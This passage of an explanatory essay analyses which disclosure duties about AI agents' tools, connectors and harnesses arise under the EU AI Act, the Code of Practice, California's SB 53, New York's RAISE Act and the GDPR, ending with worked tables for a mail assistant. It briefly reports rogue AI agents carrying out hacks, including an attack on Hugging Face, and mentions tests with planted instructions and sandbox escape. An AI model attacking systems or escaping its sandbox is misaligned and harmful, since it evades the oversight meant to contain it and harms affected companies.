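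The provider of a high-risk system depends on its suppliers for some of this information, so Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement covers anyone who supplies models, "tools, services, components, or processes" for the system. An MCP connector would almost certainly count as one of these. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

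The rule does not apply to tools and components that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many MCP servers are licensed this way, so the exemption could cover a large share of connectors. The provider can read their code, but Shi and colleagues found that descriptions often don't match it, and nobody would have to help the provider check. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. A connector's operator may rely on services that the provider has never heard of.

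Trade secrets also limit what suppliers have to share, although the rule is less clear here than elsewhere. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under two other paragraphs but doesn't mention the supplier agreements. Under the Act's preamble, suppliers should provide the information without compromising their secrets. The two sides will have to negotiate, so a small firm may get little from a large supplier.

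Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to information. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model's provider must give them enough documentation to have "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, and in it "tools" refers to the technical means a company needs to build the model into its own system. The provider may withhold trade secrets.

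The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply, turns these lists into a documentation form. Each entry shows whether it is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Providers that sign the Code also agree to give those companies further information on request, normally within 14 days. The form covers the model and how to integrate it, but has no section for the permissions of a finished agent.

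### How a harness falls between two sets of duties

Suppose a small firm builds an agent on a large company's model:

1. The large company documents the model's abilities, its inputs and outputs, and how other software can connect to it.
2. The small firm writes a harness that gives the model 20 tools and access to a mailbox. It doesn't alter the model, so it has none of a model provider's duties. Even a firm that fine-tunes a model takes on those duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
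3. The model's documentation remains accurate. It doesn't mention the 20 tools, because the large company may not know about them.
4. The finished agent is an AI system, and the small firm is its provider. Unless the agent is high-risk, the firm doesn't have to write the documentation described in Article 11.

Both companies can comply fully without anyone writing down what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the agent as two regulated objects, which may have different providers. They conclude that an agent's provider should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A firm needs something like this inventory to find out which laws apply to it, but the AI Act doesn't require the provider of an ordinary agent to publish it or give it to customers.

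Supervision is divided in a similar way. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises models and any systems that the same company builds on them. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise both Codex and its model, while the small firm's agent and the model it uses would have different supervisors.

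The Code's chapter on safety and security reduces the gap for the most powerful models. It asks their providers to consider access to tools as a possible source of risk, and to test models in conditions close to their expected use. Providers send the results to the AI Office. These tests could show that a model becomes more dangerous when it has a tool for running code, but they can't cover every harness that other companies will write.

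### The regulator

Regulators can demand much more than customers can. Article 53 protects trade secrets in what a model provider gives to other companies, but contains no such exception for documentation the AI Office can request. Officials must keep what they receive, "including trade secrets", confidential under Article 78.

The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives national authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as they need it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article doesn't classify system prompts or tool definitions as either documentation or source code. A developer would have an interest in calling them code, because the authority would then have to try other checks first.

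Article 78 restricts what officials may do with the information. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, this restriction protects companies' trade secrets as well as public security, legal proceedings and the effective implementation of the Act. Its stated aim is trustful cooperation between EU and national authorities.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies in practice, because claiming a trade secret is often enough to obstruct access, while regulators must meet the undefined standard of "strictly necessary". That standard does limit what authorities may request, but neither Article 53 nor Article 74 allows a provider to refuse a valid request because the answer is secret. The objection is more convincing for hidden tools, because an official who doesn't know that a tool exists will struggle to explain why its definition is strictly necessary.

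The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and the training-data summaries that providers must publish. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name at first. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them. Companies with inadequate safeguards risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

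Neither subject is specifically about agents' tools or permissions, but the questions about monitoring could cover them, since a company can't monitor what an agent does without recording its tool calls.

Regulators also learned of the summer's incidents before the public did. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official says both companies had informed the Commission privately. The Act may not have required this in every case, because it excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release. However, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

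There is still little official guidance on how the Act applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published none by early 2026, and that the Commission's help desk called its views "only preliminary". The July guidelines cover when an agent must identify itself, but not how a provider should document an agent's tools or whether adding a connector changes a high-risk system enough to require a new assessment.

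California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All companies covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. Critical safety incidents include events such as deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, but wouldn't include a mail agent leaking a supplier's prices.

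### The auditor

The AI Act doesn't give private auditors a general right to inspect an agent. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most powerful models should use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. But each provider still decides how to work with them and on what terms, as the August investigation at OpenAI showed.

A customer may have a stronger claim under the GDPR. If a company processes personal data on a customer's behalf, their contract must allow audits by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. A hospital could use this right to ask where its patients' data goes and which companies receive it. It could use the right to demand the results of tests for planted instructions only if it could show that the results were relevant to the security of personal data.

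SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Readers are likely to learn about an agent's tools from such an audit only if its scope includes them. If the auditor's task were to check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and the framework didn't mention connectors, readers would learn nothing about connectors from a clean report.

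California's registry of auditors can help a buyer find out who an auditor is, but registration alone doesn't give the auditor access to a harness or its traces.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that didn't show an auditor its tools would face criticism but no penalty under the accord.

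### The public

Under the AI Act, the public gets little information about tools. Model providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and some high-risk systems will appear in a public database. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter publish summaries of their safety documents when doing so helps to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove sensitive information from these summaries.

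California requires more publication, though again mainly about models. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must publish a report with each new frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and the kinds of output it produces. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law's list of required contents doesn't include an agent's tools, permissions or harness.

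Its rule on redactions is stricter than anything comparable in the AI Act. A developer may remove text from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Suppose a report states that the developer tested a model with certain tools, and the developer deletes their names. It could write:

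```
[Removed: names of two internal tools used in cyber tests.
Reason: attackers could use them to reproduce the tests.]
```

Readers would then know that two tools existed, and the attorney general could later compare the explanation with the original. But the rule covers only text that a developer removes from a document it has to publish. If the developer had never mentioned the tools, it would have nothing to redact or justify.

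SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The prohibition therefore applies more readily to a false claim that a model can't escape its sandbox than to a decoy tool that misleads a customer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach to large developers, requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Like SB 53, it targets whoever develops the model, so it would normally not cover a firm that only writes a harness.

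### A mail agent from three companies

Suppose a small firm built the purchasing manager's mail assistant using a large company's model and a third company's connector. The manager's employer buys the assistant, which exchanges messages with a supplier's sales staff. The table shows what each party must disclose to the others even without an investigation or lawsuit, first if all are in the EU and then if all are in California.

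| Who owes it | To whom | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Small firm | Documentation of the model's abilities, limits and integration, without trade secrets | What their contract requires, plus anything it has to publish |
| Model company | Regulator | Model documentation on request | Reports of critical incidents, and risk summaries if it is a large developer |
| Connector's operator | Small firm | Nothing under the AI Act, but a data-protection contract if it handles personal data for the firm | What their contract requires |
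| Small firm | Employer | Information on the other companies that process the mail for it, and a right to audit its handling of personal data | What their contract requires |
| Small firm | Supplier's staff | An agent designed to state that it is an AI and, in the Commission's view, for whom it acts | Nothing under SB 53 |
| Employer | Supplier's staff | Who receives their personal data, at least by category | Possibly a privacy notice, depending on the employer's size and business |

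In the EU, the small firm must also make sure the assistant's text carries a machine-readable mark. According to a July press release from the European Commission (2026), products already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. The mark helps software recognise generated text but doesn't identify the tools used to produce it.

The Californian column contains less because SB 53 applies only to the model company. Neither the small firm nor the connector's operator has trained a frontier model. If either company makes a false statement about its product, it may break consumer protection or contract law. If it doesn't mention a tool, the employer will usually have to show that a contract or another law required the company to disclose it.

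Many of the facts that the earlier example of a disclosure contained remain optional:

| Fact about the assistant | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt and tool definitions | Optional | Optional |
| Complete list of tools | Optional | Optional |
| Whether it asks before sending mail | Optional for a business customer, but perhaps required for a consumer | Optional |
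| Instructions it gives to subagents | Optional, though someone named in one might request her own data | Optional |
| A new version of a tool's definition | Optional, unless it changes how the companies handle personal data | Optional |
| Results of tests with planted instructions | Optional | Optional |
| A connector that copies mail to an advertiser | Disclosure required, and probably unlawful even then without a valid legal basis | Disclosure often required under privacy law, depending on the company |

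"Optional" here means that no general rule requires anyone to disclose these facts to the employer, the supplier or the public. The employer can still ask for any of them before it signs, and a national authority in the EU can demand relevant documents if it suspects that the assistant doesn't identify itself. But getting most of these facts takes a customer with bargaining power or an official with a reason to ask.

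If the employer began using the assistant to rank job applicants, it would be changing the assistant's purpose to recruitment, which the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. That change would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, it would have to document the system, log its activity and assess it.

The employer couldn't do this without the small firm's help. The amended text on the European Commission page requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and how the system fails, and give access for testing. The employer would also need a written agreement with the connector's operator, unless the operator offers it to the public under an open-source licence.

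However, the small firm has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. One sentence in the firm's terms could therefore leave the employer responsible for documenting tools even though the Act gives it no right to an explanation of them.
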